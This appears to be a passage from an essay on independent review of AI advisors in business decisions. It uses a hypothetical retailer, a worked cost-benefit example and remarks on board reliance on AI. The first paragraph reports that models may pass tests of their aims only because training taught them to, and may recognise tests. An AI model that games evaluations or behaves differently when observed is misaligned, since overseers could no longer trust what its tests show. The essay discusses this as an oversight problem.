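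Access is also of limited use without good tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on a test of its aims only because training taught it to pass such tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

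Even a perfect evaluation of Anthropic's models might not help the retailer. If the supplier pays the operator, the evidence is in the operator's contracts and system prompt, which an evaluator at the developer has no reason to see. Before she signs up for the product, the chief executive could ask the operator to agree to let an auditor inspect both and to tell her when the prompt changes. An operator that refuses may only be protecting trade secrets, but she would know that nobody outside the company can check its contracts and prompt.

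### What a review costs

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the advisor's recommendation is bad, that a bad purchase would cost the retailer $10 million, and that missing a good one would cost $3 million. A careful, independent reviewer stops 60% of bad purchases and mistakenly stops 10% of good ones. Before fees, the review is worth

0.2 × 0.6 × $10m − 0.8 × 0.1 × $3m = $960,000

If his fee and the delay cost $200,000, he is well worth hiring. On the same assumptions, a hurried reviewer who reads the memo first and catches only 20% of bad purchases is worth $160,000, so the retailer would lose money by hiring him at the same total cost. These numbers are invented, but they show why a weak review can be worse than none, even before counting the false confidence it creates. For a decision with $50,000 at stake, neither reviewer would be worth hiring at that cost.

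Delay can be the biggest drawback of a review if another bidder wants the logistics firm. In urgent cases, the bank supervisors' guidance allows a bank to use a model before it has been validated, as long as the bank limits that use and monitors the model more closely. The retailer could similarly sign an offer that lets it withdraw if the review finds a serious problem.

Experts in regional logistics who have no stake in the deal may be hard to find. Brokers and bankers know the industry, but they often earn a fee only if the purchase goes through. A retired logistics manager paid by the day may be a better choice, even if he knows less about finance.

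AI may lead boards to consult fewer outsiders. The head of Diligent, which makes board software, told Birchall that AI specialists could reduce boards' reliance on external advisers. Mark Freebairn, of the search firm Odgers, worries that boards could develop a new kind of groupthink if directors rely too heavily on a tool few of them understand. A board that replaced its outside experts with AI would lose some of the people best placed to notice the AI's errors.

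The remaining experts will often use AI themselves. This needn't ruin a review, and an AI can help a reviewer find a clause in a thousand pages of contracts. Anthropic's risk report includes a review by Claude of Anthropic's misalignment assessment. But if the finance director pastes the memo into the same advisor and asks what he should look for, his review becomes a second conversation with that advisor. The chief executive should ask him which AI tools he used, and for what, before she counts his agreement as independent.
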